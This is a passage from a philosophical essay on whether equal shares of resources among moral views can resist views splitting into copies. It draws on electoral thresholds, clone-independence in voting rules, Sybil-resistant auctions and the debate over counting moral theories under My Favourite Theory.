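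Thresholds can also exclude the views that equal shares were meant to protect. A view with one holder in a million would fall below the 5% threshold and get nothing. Lowering the threshold to one in a million would let it in, but A could then split into 750,000 entries. If the other views also split as much as possible, the tiny view would get about a millionth of the resources, the same share it would get by headcount.

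Real thresholds create the same tension on a smaller scale. South Korean parties needed 3% of the vote or five constituency seats to qualify for proportional seats until the Constitutional Court struck the rule down in January 2026. Slow News, a Korean news site, calculates that without the rule, three small parties would each have won a seat in 2024, with the seats coming from the two satellites and one other party. Two dissenting judges worried that removing the threshold might let in extremists. It had not stopped the satellites, which the main parties' voters supported. In Lesotho, which has no threshold, a party with 0.35% of the vote joined the government in 2015. Nyane thinks the ease of winning a seat encourages parties to splinter, and suggests a threshold of 0.8%, roughly one seat's share of the vote.

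Bans on affiliated lists target decoys more directly, but officials must be able to recognise the affiliation. Lesotho's parties made this easy by signing an agreement and putting the same people on two lists. Elklit notes that parties in Albania achieved a similar result in 2005 without submitting a written pact, by telling their supporters how to vote. South Korea's failed bill would have penalised parties for merging with their satellites, a penalty they could presumably have avoided by staying separate.

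Such bans can hurt small groups that cooperate for good reasons. Yong Hye-in, the only lawmaker from South Korea's Basic Income Party, entered parliament twice through the Democratic Party's satellites. Critics see this as a way for a party with little support to collect public money, but a ban might leave its supporters with no representative. ACE Project's *The MMP Electoral System Faces Political Challenges in Lesotho* points out that requiring every party to contest both kinds of seat would force parties with only regional support to run in places where they had little chance.

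Lesotho's single ballot avoids having to judge which parties are affiliated, because one vote now counts towards both kinds of seat. But it prevents people from supporting one party's local candidate and another's national list. Nyane argues that it left independent candidates in an awkward legal position, and that banning decoy alliances would have been enough. A similar rule for moral views could let each holder support only one entry, but this would limit splitting only if an entry's share depended on its number of supporters.

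A ban on affiliated views would not require counting adherents. But moral views have no candidate lists to compare, and shared members or leaders would be poor evidence, since sincere sects often share both and a careful impostor could avoid sharing either. The arbiter would have to examine what the views recommend or the reasons behind them.

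## Clones in voting theory

Voting theorists can identify duplicate candidates from the ballots alone, without examining what the candidates stand for. Tideman (1987), in *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules*, calls a group of candidates *clones* if no voter ranks anyone outside the group between two of its members, or level with one of them. Voters may disagree about which clone is best and about how good the whole group is. The idea is that if every voter keeps the group together, voters could see its members as arbitrarily similar.

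A voting rule is *independent of clones* if removing one clone never changes whether someone from its group wins or whether any particular outsider wins.

### Splitting the vote, teaming and crowding

Tideman first exploited clones when he ran for class treasurer at age 12. The other candidate was Michelle, so Tideman nominated her best friend, Charlotte. Tideman got 13 votes, Michelle 12 and Charlotte 11.

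*Vote-splitting* occurs when clones hurt each other's chances of winning. It is the usual problem with plurality voting, where each voter names one candidate and the one with the most votes wins. Suppose A beats B by 60 votes to 40. If two clones replace A and get 30 votes each, B wins with 40, although 60 voters still prefer either clone to B.

*Teaming* is the opposite problem, in which clones help each other. It affects the Borda count, in which each ballot gives a candidate one point for every candidate ranked lower. Suppose three voters prefer A to B and two prefer B to A, so A wins by 3 points to 2. B's supporters then nominate B′, whom every voter ranks just below B. B now wins with 7 points to A's 6 and B′'s 2.

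| | Points from 3 voters (A, B, B′) | Points from 2 voters (B, B′, A) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| B′ | 0 | 2 | 2 |

B now wins by 7 points to 6. With enough clones, B can win even if only a small minority prefers it to A. If a fraction p of the voters prefer B to A and there are k clones just below B on every ballot, B averages k + p points per voter and A averages (1 − p)(k + 1). B wins once k is greater than 1/p − 2, so a tenth of the voters would need nine clones.

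In *crowding*, clones of one candidate change which of the other candidates wins. Copeland's method can score candidates by their head-to-head wins minus losses. Suppose C beats A, A beats B, and B and C tie. C wins with a score of 1, while A has 0. If two clones of B enter and have the same results as B against A and C, A has three wins and one loss, for a score of 2. C still has 1, so A wins.

The equal-share rule has the same fault as the Borda count, but in a purer form, because a second entry always raises a family's total share, however few people hold it. The rule does not cause crowding, because when A splits, the shares of B and C shrink in the same proportion.

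### How ranked pairs works

Tideman examined 13 voting rules and found only two that were independent of clones. One was the alternative vote, or instant-runoff voting. Voters rank the candidates, and officials repeatedly eliminate the candidate with the fewest first places and pass those votes to the next remaining candidate on each ballot. When a clone is eliminated, its votes go to the remaining clones, so the group loses nothing by running several candidates. Freeman, Brill and Conitzer proved that, among rules that score candidates and eliminate them in rounds, only the alternative vote has an independence-of-clones property.

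But the alternative vote can eliminate a candidate who would beat every other candidate head to head, and it can make a candidate lose because some voters ranked them higher. The other rule that passed declares a tie whenever the leading candidates beat one another in a circle. Tideman therefore devised a new rule, *ranked pairs*, which works as follows.

1. Compare every pair of candidates and record who wins and by how many votes.
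2. List these results from the largest margin to the smallest.
3. Go down the list and fix each result in the final ranking, unless it contradicts results already there.
4. Elect the candidate at the top of the ranking.

In one of Tideman's examples, 27 voters rank five candidates, of whom V, W and X are clones.

| Margin | Result | What ranked pairs does |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | W beats X | Fixes it |
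| 9 | V beats W | Fixes it, which also puts V above X |
| 7 | X beats V | Skips it, because V is already above X |
| 5 | Y beats Z | Fixes it |
| 3 | V, W and X each beat Y | Fixes all three |
| 1 | Z beats V, W and X | Skips all three, because Z is already below Y |

V wins. If V withdrew, the same steps would elect W, another of the clones.

The minimax rule, by contrast, elects the candidate whose worst defeat is smallest. V, W and X each suffer their worst defeat against another clone, by 7, 9 and 11 votes respectively. Y loses to all three clones, but its worst defeat is by only 3 votes, so Y wins. The clones lose this election only because of their results against each other. If V withdrew, W's worst defeat would be by a single vote, and W would win.

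Ranked pairs avoids this because clones have identical margins against any outsider. Those results appear at the same point on the list, so the clones stay together in the final ranking. A contest between two clones affects only their order within the group.

Identical margins also produce ties. Zavist and Tideman (1989), in *Complete independence of clones in the ranked pairs rule*, found that the original ranked pairs rule failed independence of clones in a small set of cases, and added a tie-breaking rule that fixed them.

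Tideman had already noticed that an equal-chance lottery among candidates tied for first place rewards cloning. If A ties with B, each has a one-half chance, but if A has a clone that also ties, A and the clone have a two-thirds chance between them. This lottery is the equal-share rule applied to chances of winning instead of resources. Tideman's solution is to pick a voter at random and elect the tied candidate whom that voter ranks highest. The chance that a group of clones wins then depends on headcount, because it equals the fraction of voters who prefer one of its members to the other tied candidates, and adding clones does not change that fraction.

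### Choosing among the clones

*Composition consistency* is stricter than independence of clones because it also settles which of the clones should win. It goes back to Laffond, Lainé and Laslier in 1996, as Delemazure notes in *Independence of Approximate Clones* (2026). A voting rule is composition-consistent if applying it in two stages always gives the same result as a single election with every candidate on the ballot. The first stage treats each group of clones as one candidate, and the second is an election within the winning group.

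The alternative vote fails this test. Suppose A₁ and A₂ are clones, and 100 voters rank the candidates like this:

- 35 voters: A₂, A₁, B
- 25 voters: A₁, A₂, B
- 40 voters: B, A₁, A₂

Under the alternative vote, A₁ has the fewest first places and drops out, and A₂ then beats B by 60 to 40. In two stages, the A group beats B by 60 to 40, and A₁ then beats A₂ by 65 to 35. The right group wins either way, but the alternative vote elects A₂ even though most voters prefer A₁. Ranked pairs elects A₁. It also gives the same result in one stage or two in Tideman's example, where the clones come first as a group and V comes first among them.

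A group of clones can contain smaller groups of clones. According to Delemazure, Berker and colleagues used this nesting in 2025 to define the distance between two candidates as the size of the smallest group of clones that contains both.

A similar two-stage rule would divide resources first among families of views and then within each family. If A's holders split, they would divide only their own third. This would remove the incentive to split, but the arbiter would have to know which views belong to which family, whereas in an election the ballots provide that information.

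### Exact clones are rare

The arbiter could try to get the same information by asking everyone to rank the listed moral views. If nobody ranked another view between two of them, the arbiter would count those two as one.

But a single ballot can break up a pair of clones. If each of eight billion people had a one-in-a-million chance of putting some other view between two nearly identical ones, whether by mistake or from unusual convictions, about 8,000 people would do this. The test would also be easy to cheat, because A's holders could keep two entries by getting just one person to rank B between them.

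Delemazure agrees that exact clones are unlikely in any large election, and proposes two ways to measure how close two candidates are to being clones. The first is the fraction of voters who do not rank them next to each other, and the second is the average number of candidates ranked between them. The two measures can give different results. In an example with ten voters and 100 candidates, nine voters rank two candidates next to each other and the tenth ranks one first and the other last. The pair scores 0.1 on the first measure, which makes them nearly clones, but 9.8 on the second, because 98 candidates separate them on the tenth ballot.

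Voting rules that protect against exact clones do not always protect against near-clones. Delemazure shows that with four or more candidates, neither ranked pairs nor the alternative vote is always safe from near-clones, however close to exact they are. The same is true of Schulze's rule, which is also independent of exact clones. With three candidates, a weaker guarantee holds if the clones are close enough to exact. The evidence from real votes is more encouraging, however. In data from Scottish local elections, figure-skating judges' rankings and small citizens' juries, Delemazure found that near-clones were common in some settings, but that the closer a pair was to being exact clones, the less often removing one of them changed the winner.

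Tideman considered merging any clones before applying a voting rule, but found this unsatisfying because the outcome can jump at the boundary where two candidates stop counting as clones. The jump would be large under an equal-share rule. If the arbiter merged any two entries that 95% of people ranked together, one ballot near that threshold could decide whether A's holders got a third of all resources or half. Weights that changed gradually with similarity would avoid the jump.

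### When moral theories are the voters

Philosophers have also applied voting theory to one person's moral uncertainty. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) treats moral theories as voters and the available actions as candidates, and weights each theory's vote by the person's credence in it. When the theories only rank actions and don't specify how much better one is than another, the book recommends the Borda count.

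Their choice of the Borda count over ranked pairs is surprising, given how badly the Borda count handles clones. They reject ranked pairs because, unlike the Borda count, it can produce a worse result by a theory's standards when confidence in that theory increases. In one of their cases, a military commander has four options and some credence in five theories. Raising the credence in one theory from 1/16 to 1/4 makes ranked pairs switch from option D to option B, even though that theory ranks D above B.

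The philosopher Graham Oddie illustrated the problem of clones with an example. A runaway train is about to kill five people. Sophie can do nothing, flip a switch that sends the train towards one person instead, or push a large man in front of it. She gives some credence to each of three moral theories.

| Theory | Credence | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 40% | Switch, push, nothing |
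| Simple Kantianism | 30% | Nothing, then switch and push equally |
| Sophisticated Kantianism | 30% | Nothing, switch, push |

Here an action's score from each theory is the number of actions ranked below it minus the number ranked above it, multiplied by Sophie's percentage credence in that theory. Flipping the switch wins with a total of 50 points, against 40 for doing nothing. But suppose she can flip the switch to the left or to the right, with the same effect. If these count as two actions, each still scores 50, but doing nothing rises to 60 and wins, even though the number of ways to flip the switch should not matter morally.

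MacAskill and colleagues respond by giving each action a size, with all the sizes adding up to one, which they call a *measure* over the options. An action's score then depends on the total size of the actions below and above it, instead of their number. If each of the three original actions has size 1/3, flipping the switch scores 16.7 and doing nothing scores 13.3. Dividing "flip the switch" into flipping it left and flipping it right also divides its size, so the scores stay the same.

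The measure gives actions a conserved weight, just as credence does for theories. It stops the result from depending on how finely someone divides the actions, but the result still depends on their sizes. If pushing the man had a size of 0.1 and the other two actions had 0.45 each, doing nothing would win by 11 points to −2. The solution therefore needs good reasons for choosing one set of sizes over another.

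The measure also applies only to actions. MacAskill and colleagues say they cannot see how to use a measure to decide when two moral theories are really one. The Borda count doesn't require this, because dividing a theory's credence between versions that rank the actions identically leaves every score unchanged. An equal-share rule ignores credence, so it would need a way to tell when two theories are the same.

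### Duplicate claimants

Independence of clones protects voters from duplicate options, but it takes the voters as given and assumes that nobody votes twice. Under an equal-share rule, each entry on the list gets an equal share, so registering one view twice is more like voting twice than like nominating a second candidate.

Computer scientists call it a *Sybil attack* when one person creates many false identities to gain influence over a system. *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms* (Mazorra Roig and Della Penna, 2023) credits John Douceur with identifying the attack. In the paper's simplest example, a reward is shared equally among all the identities that claim it. The arithmetic is the same as for splitting a moral view.

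Economists study a similar problem in auctions. A rule is *false-name-proof* if nobody can gain by taking part under several names. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction, a well-known design, is not. It gives the goods to the bidders who value them most, and charges each winner for the value that their presence takes away from others. Suppose one bidder would pay 10 for a pair of items and another would pay 8, and neither wants just one. The first bidder should win. But if the second bids 8 for each item under two different names, those bids total 16 and win. Each name pays only 2, because the others would get 10 in value without it and get 8 with it, so the second bidder gets both items for 4.

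To stop this, an auction must make buying a bundle under several names cost at least as much as buying it under one. *False-name-proofness with Bid Withdrawal* (2012) proves a stricter version of this condition for bidders who can also submit extra false bids and then withdraw them. *False-name-proof Mechanisms for Hiring a Team* (2011) applies the same approach to people selling their labour, with a payment rule under which a contractor who poses as several can only lower their own pay.

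Mazorra Roig and Della Penna report a result by Makoto Yokoo and colleagues that no false-name-proof auction for bundles of goods can always give the goods to the people who value them most. Under some further assumptions, such an auction with m goods achieves at most 2/(m + 1) of the possible value in the worst case, which is a fifth when there are nine goods.

Mazorra Roig and Della Penna suggest shrinking a shared reward as more claimants appear. Suppose entries are free and an equal-share rule gives each of n entries a portion f(n). Someone who adds a second entry would get 2f(n + 1) instead of f(n), so to remove the incentive to add entries, the portion has to fall by at least half with every new one. If a lone entry gets everything, three entries can get at most a quarter each, and ten can get at most 1/512 each. Ten honest views would then leave at least 98% of the resources unused.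 When ten families compete by splitting, as in the earlier contest, each keeps 1%, about five times as much as this rule would allow. With seven or more families, each gets less under this rule than in the contest.

Mazorra Roig and Della Penna show that claimants can do better if they share some knowledge of how many of them there are. For example, an arbiter who knew there were ten views could give each a tenth and start halving the portions only at the eleventh entry. This requires a count of the views, which the equal-share rule lacks.

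Vetoes are another way to give views equal standing. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna cite a proof that, if a voting rule is false-name-proof and meets several other standard conditions, either any single voter can get an item approved or any single voter can block it. A second copy of a view adds nothing to its veto, so nobody would gain by splitting. But a sham view could block as much as a sincere one, and two views with opposite aims could keep each other from using any galaxy.

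### Why identity checks do not carry over

Online systems can instead try to verify who is behind each identity, or make identities hard to acquire. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna list three kinds of defence. None is foolproof, and each would change an equal-share rule in a different way.

- **Unique identifiers** tie each account to one person. For moral views, they could confirm that every entry has real holders and that nobody has registered under two entries. But a view with six billion holders has plenty of people to put behind each of its sects.
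- **Proof of work and proof of stake** require participants to spend computing power or commit money. Applied to views, they would favour those with rich holders.
- **Reputation systems** trust identities with a long record. They would favour old religions over new ideas, and a sect could build up a record long before the division of resources.

Identity checks work because people are easy to count once nobody is hiding anything. A thousand false accounts belong to a definite number of people, and a good enough investigation would find that number. But even if the holders of A honestly told the arbiter everything they believe, it could still be unclear whether they hold one view or two, and better evidence about who they are would not settle the question.

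## Telling views apart by what they prescribe

The arbiter could count two views as one if they always prescribe the same actions. Philosophers have tried this with moral theories, to rescue a rule for people who are unsure which theory is true. That rule requires a count of theories, much as the equal-share rule requires a count of views.

### Acting on a favourite theory

*My Favourite Theory* is the rule that you should do only what is permitted by the moral theory you find most credible. In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson (2022) notes that many people handle moral doubt this way, calling themselves Kantians, libertarians or utilitarians and trying to live accordingly.

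My Favourite Theory also needs no exchange rate between theories, because only one theory matters at a time. Its main rival, maximising expected choiceworthiness, does need one, because it scores each option by every theory and averages the scores, weighted by credence. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, call this the most popular rule in the field, though they would rather divide resources in proportion to credence. The exchange rate is hard to set. Suppose everyone in a population of eight billion gains one unit of wellbeing. Total utilitarians count a gain of eight billion and average utilitarians count a gain of one, so if the units are treated as equal, average utilitarianism will hardly ever affect a decision. Gustafsson thinks any other exchange rate would be arbitrary.

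My Favourite Theory ignores the stakes. Suppose someone could seriously harm one group of people to prevent a slightly greater harm to another. They are 51% confident that harming people is no worse than failing to protect them, which would make holding back slightly wrong. But they are 49% confident in a theory on which going ahead would be gravely wrong. Under My Favourite Theory they should go ahead, which MacAskill and colleagues consider reckless. Bostrom, in *Moral uncertainty towards a solution*, warns of the "dangerous and unstable extremism" of letting a favourite theory decide everything.

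Ties between views are also a problem for the rule. MacAskill and colleagues imagine John, who is evenly divided between a pro-choice view and a radical pro-life view. If he may follow either, he could sabotage an abortion clinic on Wednesday and punish himself for it on Thursday. The philosophers Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended the rule in a 2014 paper, *In Defence of My Favourite Theory*. Under their version, John would have to follow whichever of the two theories he has gone longer without violating.

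### How the count changes the advice

A more serious objection, which goes back to Toby Ord and Nick Bostrom, is that what My Favourite Theory recommends depends on how people count theories. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, Sophie can kill one person to save ten. She has 60% credence in utilitarianism and 40% in a non-consequentialist theory that forbids the killing, so under My Favourite Theory she should kill. She then notices that her utilitarianism is two slightly different theories, and divides the 60% between them.

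| | Non-consequentialism | Utilitarianism, version 1 | Utilitarianism, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophie's credence | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Kill one to save ten | Wrong | Permitted | Permitted |
| Refrain | Permitted | Wrong | Wrong |

Non-consequentialism is now her favourite theory, so she has to refrain from killing, although she is still 60% confident that killing is right. My Favourite Theory works like plurality voting, in which similar candidates split the vote. A theory therefore loses influence under My Favourite Theory when it splits, whereas a view gains influence under the equal-share rule.

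Gustafsson and Torpman replied that two theories count as versions of one theory if and only if you are certain that you will never face a situation in which they prescribe different things.

This makes sense for a rule whose only purpose is to guide action. If two theories will never disagree about anything Sophie has to decide, she can follow both, and it makes no difference to her which is true. Gustafsson and Torpman proposed the criterion only for use with My Favourite Theory. For other purposes, two theories that reach the same verdicts for different reasons might still count as two.

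The criterion gives Sophie a definite but odd answer. If her two versions of utilitarianism will never disagree about any choice she faces, they count as one theory and she should kill. If there is any chance that they will disagree, even once and about something unrelated, they count as two and she should refrain. So whether she should kill someone today could depend on whether she might face an unusual choice about pensions in thirty years.

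### A favourite with 2% of the credence

MacAskill and colleagues think the criterion creates a bigger problem than it solves. In their example, Tracy has to choose between allocating resources unequally, for a larger total benefit, and allocating them so that a slightly smaller total is distributed equally. She is almost certain of *prioritarianism*, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. But she doesn't know exactly how much more, and the possible answers have different implications in a few very rare cases.

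Under the criterion, each answer is a separate theory. Tracy has 2% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in each of 98 versions of prioritarianism. Utilitarianism is her favourite theory, so she has to choose the unequal distribution, even though she is 98% confident it is wrong. MacAskill and colleagues expect that any real person would have only a "vanishingly small credence" in their favourite theory, because everyone is unsure about details of this kind.

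Gustafsson and Torpman had discussed a similar case, with a hundred versions of Kantianism, and kept their criterion even though the result is just as awkward. Someone who is 99% confident in Kantianism, with that confidence split equally among a hundred versions, has 0.99% credence in each. That person would therefore always act on a rival theory that had the remaining 1%.

Gustafsson has since argued that the objection about Tracy must rest on one of two ideas. One is that people should do whatever is most likely to be right, a rule known as *My Favourite Option*. It doesn't depend on how anyone counts theories, and it gives Tracy the answer that MacAskill and colleagues want. But it can lead people in circles. Suppose someone has equal credence in three theories, which rank three options like this:

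- Theory 1: A, B, C
- Theory 2: B, C, A
- Theory 3: C, A, B

Two of three theories rank A above B, two rank B above C, and two rank C above A. Someone who always chose the option more likely to be right could swap A for C, C for B and B for A, and end up where they started. If they paid a little for each swap, they would be worse off according to all three theories.

The objection could rest on the weaker idea that a theory with minuscule credence shouldn't override a near-certainty. Gustafsson replies that this can also produce cyclic rankings, though less often. Suppose a hundred theories, each with 1% credence, rank a hundred options in the same repeating order, but each theory starts from a different option. Then each option beats the next with 99% credence, and the last beats the first with 99% credence too.

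Gustafsson's other diagnosis is that people think the versions of prioritarianism obviously belong together. If so, there must be a better way to count theories, and My Favourite Theory could use it. This is a fair point, but an arbiter would need a criterion that works for every family of theories, and a strong intuition about 98 kinds of prioritarianism doesn't provide one.

Gustafsson also considers the complaint that the criterion is biased against theories with an arbitrary element, because people will rarely have much credence in any one exact version. Gustafsson suggests that this bias "may be founded", since arbitrariness is a fault in a moral theory.

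MacAskill and colleagues describe another reply, from an unpublished paper in which Gustafsson accuses them of assuming that a conscientious person would never do what is almost certainly wrong. They say they reject this assumption, because their own rule can favour an option that is almost certainly wrong if enough is at stake on the other side. They also consider a coarser form of My Favourite Theory, which groups theories whose values can be compared and follows the group with the most credence. This would help Tracy if she could compare her versions of prioritarianism. If she couldn't, each version would form its own group, and she would again have to follow utilitarianism.

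### Why Gustafsson gave up the rule

Although Gustafsson still defends the criterion, the main argument of the 2022 paper is that people should reject My Favourite Theory.

Suppose you give two theories, T₁ and T₂, a credence of one half each. You know that a new paper will soon raise your credence in one of them to 60%, but not which one. If the paper favours T₁, you will have to choose between a safe option, worth 4 on either theory, and a risky option, worth 5 on T₁ and 1 on T₂. If it favours T₂, you will have the same safe option, but the risky one will be worth 1 on T₁ and 5 on T₂. Under My Favourite Theory, you should take the risky option in both cases, because it is worth 5 on the theory you will then favour.

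Before the paper appears, there is a 60% chance that it will favour T₁ if T₁ is true, so the plan of always taking the risky option has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4. The expected value is also 3.4 if T₂ is true. Always taking the safe option is worth 4 on both theories. My Favourite Theory therefore commits you to a plan that is worse according to every theory you think might be true. This happens whenever the paper moves your credence by less than 25 percentage points.

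This argument never compares value on one theory with value on another, so a defender of My Favourite Theory cannot dismiss it by saying that such comparisons are meaningless. Gustafsson extends it to other rules that avoid these comparisons, including My Favourite Option and the Borda count. The argument is not an objection to the criterion for counting theories, since T₁ and T₂ would be two theories under any way of counting. An arbiter could therefore still adopt the criterion for another purpose.

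In 2020 Jennifer Rose Carr proposed that people divide their credence among narrower moral hypotheses that don't add up to whole theories. *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparisons*, a reply to Carr, argues that her proposal doesn't remove the need to justify comparisons of value. The proposal wouldn't help the arbiter either, because the arbiter would have to count hypotheses instead of theories.

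### One view per holder, or more

Gustafsson and Torpman's criterion concerns the choices one person might face. For dividing resources, the natural equivalent is to count two views as one if and only if they would never recommend different uses of the resources.

If views are told apart by what they prescribe, nobody can gain by registering an exact copy of a view or by rewording its principles. This also settles some of the earlier hard cases. Annie and Bob, with their different deities, hold two views. Each egoist counts as holding a separate view, which is clear but would leave the egoists with nearly everything.

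It is also easy to exploit. The holders of A could divide into sects that disagree only about what colour to paint certain moons. With ten moons and two colours, they could form 1,024 sects, each recommending a slightly different use of the resources. If B and C each remained a single view, A's sects would together get 99.8% of the total.

Even if the arbiter could detect insincere disagreements about moons, many sincere disagreements would remain. Forethought describes ethics as having many "free parameters", questions that a general theory leaves open. Two people might both come to accept classical utilitarianism, which says to maximise the balance of pleasure over suffering, and still disagree about which experiences are best. Many possible experiences are ones that nobody has had yet. MacAskill and Moorhouse write that if there are no objective moral facts to guide them, their chance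 of agreeing is like that of two people picking the same needle from an astronomically large haystack.

Some of these disagreements are factual. Forethought points out that two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect it to have different consequences. Two utilitarians may recommend different kinds of digital mind because they disagree about which produces pleasure most efficiently. The arbiter could set such cases aside by asking what each view would recommend if everyone agreed on the facts. But agreeing on the facts wouldn't settle which pleasures are best, how to trade them off against other goods, or how quickly each additional unit of the same thing declines in value.

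A fairly small number of such questions is enough to give everyone a view of their own. Thirty-three yes-or-no questions have about 8.6 billion possible combinations of answers, more than there are people in the earlier example. People who agree on one question often agree on others, so separating everyone would take more than 33 yes-or-no questions. But many of the open questions have far more than two possible answers.

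If every person held a different view, giving each view an equal share would give each person an equal share. The rule would then amount to division by headcount, which it was meant to replace.

Forethought expects that advanced AI could let each person run billions of simulations of their own moral reflection, with different starting points and methods. The simulations could reach different conclusions, because people also have to choose how much weight to give their intuitions and how far they are willing to move from their present values. If each conclusion counted as a view, one person could add billions of views to the count.

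This argument is weaker if there are objective moral facts. Forethought thinks people would then be more likely to end up with the same moral beliefs, although they may not want to act on them. The number of views might therefore fall over time, but the arbiter would have to divide the resources before anyone knew whether it would.

Unless every holder counts as having a separate view, the number of views depends on how detailed people's disagreements are. Suppose A's six billion holders each have a slightly different idea of the best experience, while C's half a billion holders all want the galaxies left exactly as they are. A then counts as six billion views and C as one, so C's holders together get less than a six-billionth of the resources. Equal shares therefore favour theories with many open questions, because each version gets a share. My Favourite Theory has the opposite bias, because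 each version of such a theory has so little credence. Gustafsson defends that bias by arguing that a theory deserves to lose influence for being arbitrary. His argument would count against using the same criterion for equal shares, because there an arbitrary theory gains influence.

### Views that differ by degrees

Tracy had 98 versions of prioritarianism, but there could be infinitely many. One way to be a prioritarian is to add up the k-th roots of everyone's wellbeing. If k is 1, this is utilitarianism. If k is 2, the value of a life is the square root of its wellbeing, so a small benefit to someone at level 1 counts four times as much as the same benefit to someone at level 16. If k is 4, it counts eight times as much.

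Suppose k can be any number from 1 to 4. Any two values of k lead to different recommendations in some possible case, so the criterion implies that there are infinitely many views. They cannot all get the same positive share, because the total would be infinite.

The arbiter might instead give equal shares to equal stretches of the range. Values of k below 2 make up one third of the range from 1 to 4, so moderate prioritarians would get a third of the resources. But taking the kth root of a number is the same as raising it to the power of 1/k, so the same theories can also be described by the exponent 1/k, which runs from 1/4 to 1. The moderates have exponents above 1/2, which make up two thirds of that range, so their share would double just because the arbiter had written the formula differently.

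A third option is to use the extra weight each version gives to someone at level 1 compared with someone at level 16, and this gives another answer.

| What the arbiter divides evenly | Its range | Share for versions with k below 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The root, k | 1 to 4 | 33% |
| The extra weight for the worse-off person | 1 to 8 times | 43% |
| The exponent, 1/k | 1/4 to 1 | 67% |

None of these descriptions is obviously right. The extra weight is probably the easiest to understand, but it depends on the choice of levels 1 and 16.

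Counting the versions does not help, because any two stretches of the range contain equally many values of k, however short they are. For example, doubling every number from 1 to 2 gives every number from 2 to 4, so there are as many values below 2 as above it. That is no reason for an even split, since a similar calculation can match any other two stretches.

The arbiter could keep the number of versions finite by counting only those that somebody accepts. But few prioritarians have an exact value of k in mind, so the arbiter would have to decide how precisely to ask for it. Rounding k to the nearest whole number gives at most four versions, and rounding to the nearest tenth gives at most 31. If every version has a holder and there are two other views on the list, the prioritarians get 67% of the resources with whole numbers and 94% with tenths.

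Continuous parameters also make Tracy's problem worse. If she spread her credence smoothly over every value of k, she would have zero credence in each exact version. Utilitarianism would then be her favourite theory even if she had very little credence in it.

### Ignoring small differences

The arbiter could respond by overlooking small differences and counting two views as one if they agree in nearly all the cases likely to arise. Tracy's prioritarians would then count as one view, because they disagree only about very rare cases.

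But which cases are likely depends on what people can do. In Forethought's example, the people who value pleasure and those who value satisfied preferences might count as one view today, and separate only once they had the technology to build whatever kind of life they thought best. An arbiter who divided the galaxies on the basis of everyday cases would merge views just before their differences became important.

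It would be better to ask only about large-scale uses of resources. Two people who would do the same things with a galaxy could then share an entry even if they disagreed about white lies. This removes many irrelevant differences, including some that people could invent to gain entries. But it keeps the disagreement about which experiences are best, which could matter most at a large scale. A utilitarian who got a galaxy full of the wrong pleasures might think most of its potential value had been wasted.

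The arbiter could measure how much each side would lose in this way. For example, two views might count as one if the holders of each thought the other's use of a galaxy at least 90% as good as their own. Both sides have to agree, because one may lose much more than the other. Someone who cares only about bliss might be nearly satisfied with a galaxy of blissful and wise beings, while someone who thinks bliss is worthless without wisdom would see no value in a galaxy of blissful fools.

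But small differences add up. Suppose three groups of utilitarians, X, Y and Z, disagree about how much of a good life should be calm and how much exciting. X wants 20% calm, Y wants 28% and Z wants 36%. Each group thinks a life loses 1% of its value for every percentage point by which it misses the group's ideal. X and Y would each think the other's galaxy 92% as good as their own, so their views count as one, and so do those of Y and Z. But X and Z would think each other's only 84% as good, so their views count as two.

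Being the same view ought to be *transitive*, meaning that if X is the same view as Y, and Y is the same as Z, then X is the same as Z. Gustafsson and Torpman's exact criterion has this property, because if X never disagrees with Y and Y never disagrees with Z, then X never disagrees with Z. A criterion that tolerates small differences lacks it, and so does the version based on likely cases. If X and Y disagree in 1% of cases, and so do Y and Z, then X and Z can disagree in 2%. A 1% limit would then count X and Y as the same view, and Y and Z as the same view, but not X and Z.

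The arbiter could count everyone in such a chain as one view. But with enough small steps, a chain could connect people who want no calm to people who want only calm. A chain would connect prioritarians to utilitarians in the same way, as k fell gradually to 1. Chains would also give people a new way to cheat. Suppose the only views on the list are X, Z and an unrelated view, W, each with a third of the resources. If W's supporters registered Y, it would link X to Z and leave only two views. W's share would rise from a third to a half, and the holders of X and Z would have to share the other half with Y.

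Alternatively, the arbiter could require every pair within a group to be close. Then X and Y could form a group without Z, or Y and Z could form one without X. With W on the list, there are three shares either way, but X's holders share a third with Y's under the first grouping and get a third to themselves under the second.

Fixed boundaries would prevent both problems, since every view would fall into exactly one band, but the grouping would depend on where the boundaries were. Boundaries at 25%, 50% and 75% calm would put Y and Z together and leave X separate, while boundaries at 10%, 35% and 60% would put X and Y together and leave Z separate. The width of the bands matters even more. If every band had holders and W were the only other view, four bands would give these utilitarians 80% of the resources, and twenty bands would give them 95%.

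## Telling views apart by their reasons

The arbiter could compare the reasons behind two views' recommendations instead of measuring how far apart the recommendations are. If people with the same reason count as holding the same view, all the prioritarians get one share between them, whatever root they use, because they all want to give priority to the worse off. Having the same reason is also transitive, so the arbiter would not have to cut a chain of near neighbours into groups.

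The boundary would fall in an odd place, though. A prioritarian whose root is 1.01 counts a small benefit to someone at level 1 about 3% more than the same benefit to someone at level 16. This person would hardly ever disagree with a utilitarian, but would share an entry with prioritarians who count the first benefit eight times as much as the second.

Comparing reasons can also separate people who recommend the same things. One group might leave a galaxy untouched because it values wilderness, and another because it believes God commands it. Philosophers disagree about whether two theories with the same verdicts can be different theories. Much of that debate is about attempts to restate other moral theories as forms of consequentialism.

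### Copying a theory's verdicts

*Act-consequentialism* is the view that an act is right if no alternative has a better outcome. To *consequentialize* a rival theory is to rank outcomes so that act-consequentialism gives the same verdicts as the rival. The philosopher Jamie Dreier described the basic method in 1993, which is to count whatever the rival theory treats as relevant about an act as part of the outcome.

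Suppose the rival theory forbids breaking a promise, even to stop other people from breaking theirs. Copying it takes four steps, most of which Marius Baumann sets out in the book chapter *Going Algorithmic*.

1. **Count the act as part of its outcome.** If Abe breaks a promise, the resulting world is one in which Abe broke a promise, and the ranking can mark it down for that.
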